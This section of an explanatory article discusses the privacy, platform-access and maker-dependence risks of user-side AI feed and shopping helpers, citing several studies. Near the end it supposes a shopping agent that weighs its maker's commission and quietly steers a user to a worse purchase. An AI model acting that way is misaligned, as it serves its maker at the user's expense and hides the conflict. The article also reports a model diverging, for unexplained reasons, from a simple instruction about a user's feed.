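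### Privacy, access and the helper's maker

The information that makes these helpers useful can also expose their users. Alexandria sends the posts in a person's feed and the values she has chosen to the researchers' server. Dawn's screenshots can contain almost anything she does on her computer. A program on the computer discards images from sensitive websites, and the researchers used services that guaranteed private analysis or didn't keep the data. A company selling a similar agent might not take these precautions. A screenshot of an inbox also contains messages from other people, who haven't agreed to share them.

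Zhao and colleagues warn that others could use the technology for surveillance or persuasion, and that people may dislike having a machine draw such personal conclusions about them. Asking users questions can be much less intrusive than taking four days of screenshots. It also seems the better choice when a helper only needs to know whether its user is more like Ruth or Colin, because a handful of answers could be enough to tell, as long as the mistakes in them are independent.

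User-side helpers also depend on access to the platform. An extension that reads a site's pages can stop working when the site changes them, and browser extensions generally can't alter what a phone app shows. AgentRecommender opens extra pages, which can slow the user down and add load to the service. Sato suggests storing the recommendations the user comes across in ordinary use and searching those instead. Some platforms are more open. According to Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, Bluesky lets people subscribe to different feed algorithms, and tools such as Skyfeed and Graze let them build their own.

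The helper may also affect the platform's data. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ask whether a platform would learn from people's clicks on a re-ranked feed and start to favour similar posts. That could be useful, but a helper's background activity might mislead the platform. If a platform mistook Alexandria's automatic scrolling or AgentRecommender's page visits for the user's own behaviour, it would draw conclusions from content she never saw.

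Users also depend on the company that makes the language model. In a separate test, Ghasemian and colleagues told the models to prioritize partisan content, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 590 of 600 requests. Many people would approve of that. The researchers couldn't determine why Sol also behaved differently from the other models under the simple instruction to match the watch history. An ordinary user would be even less able to tell whether her feed reflected her instructions or the company's rules.

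A shopping agent's maker might earn a commission as well. Suppose a steel kettle is worth $12 more to the user than its price and earns the maker $1, while a glass one is worth $10 more than its price and earns the maker $5. An agent that maximises the sum of the user's gain and the commission will recommend the glass kettle. The user is $2 worse off than she would have been with the steel one, and may never notice because she still likes the kettle she bought. If the maker charged a subscription fee instead, it would still need a way to tell whether the agent was serving people well, and the easiest things to count would be how often they used it and how many renewed.
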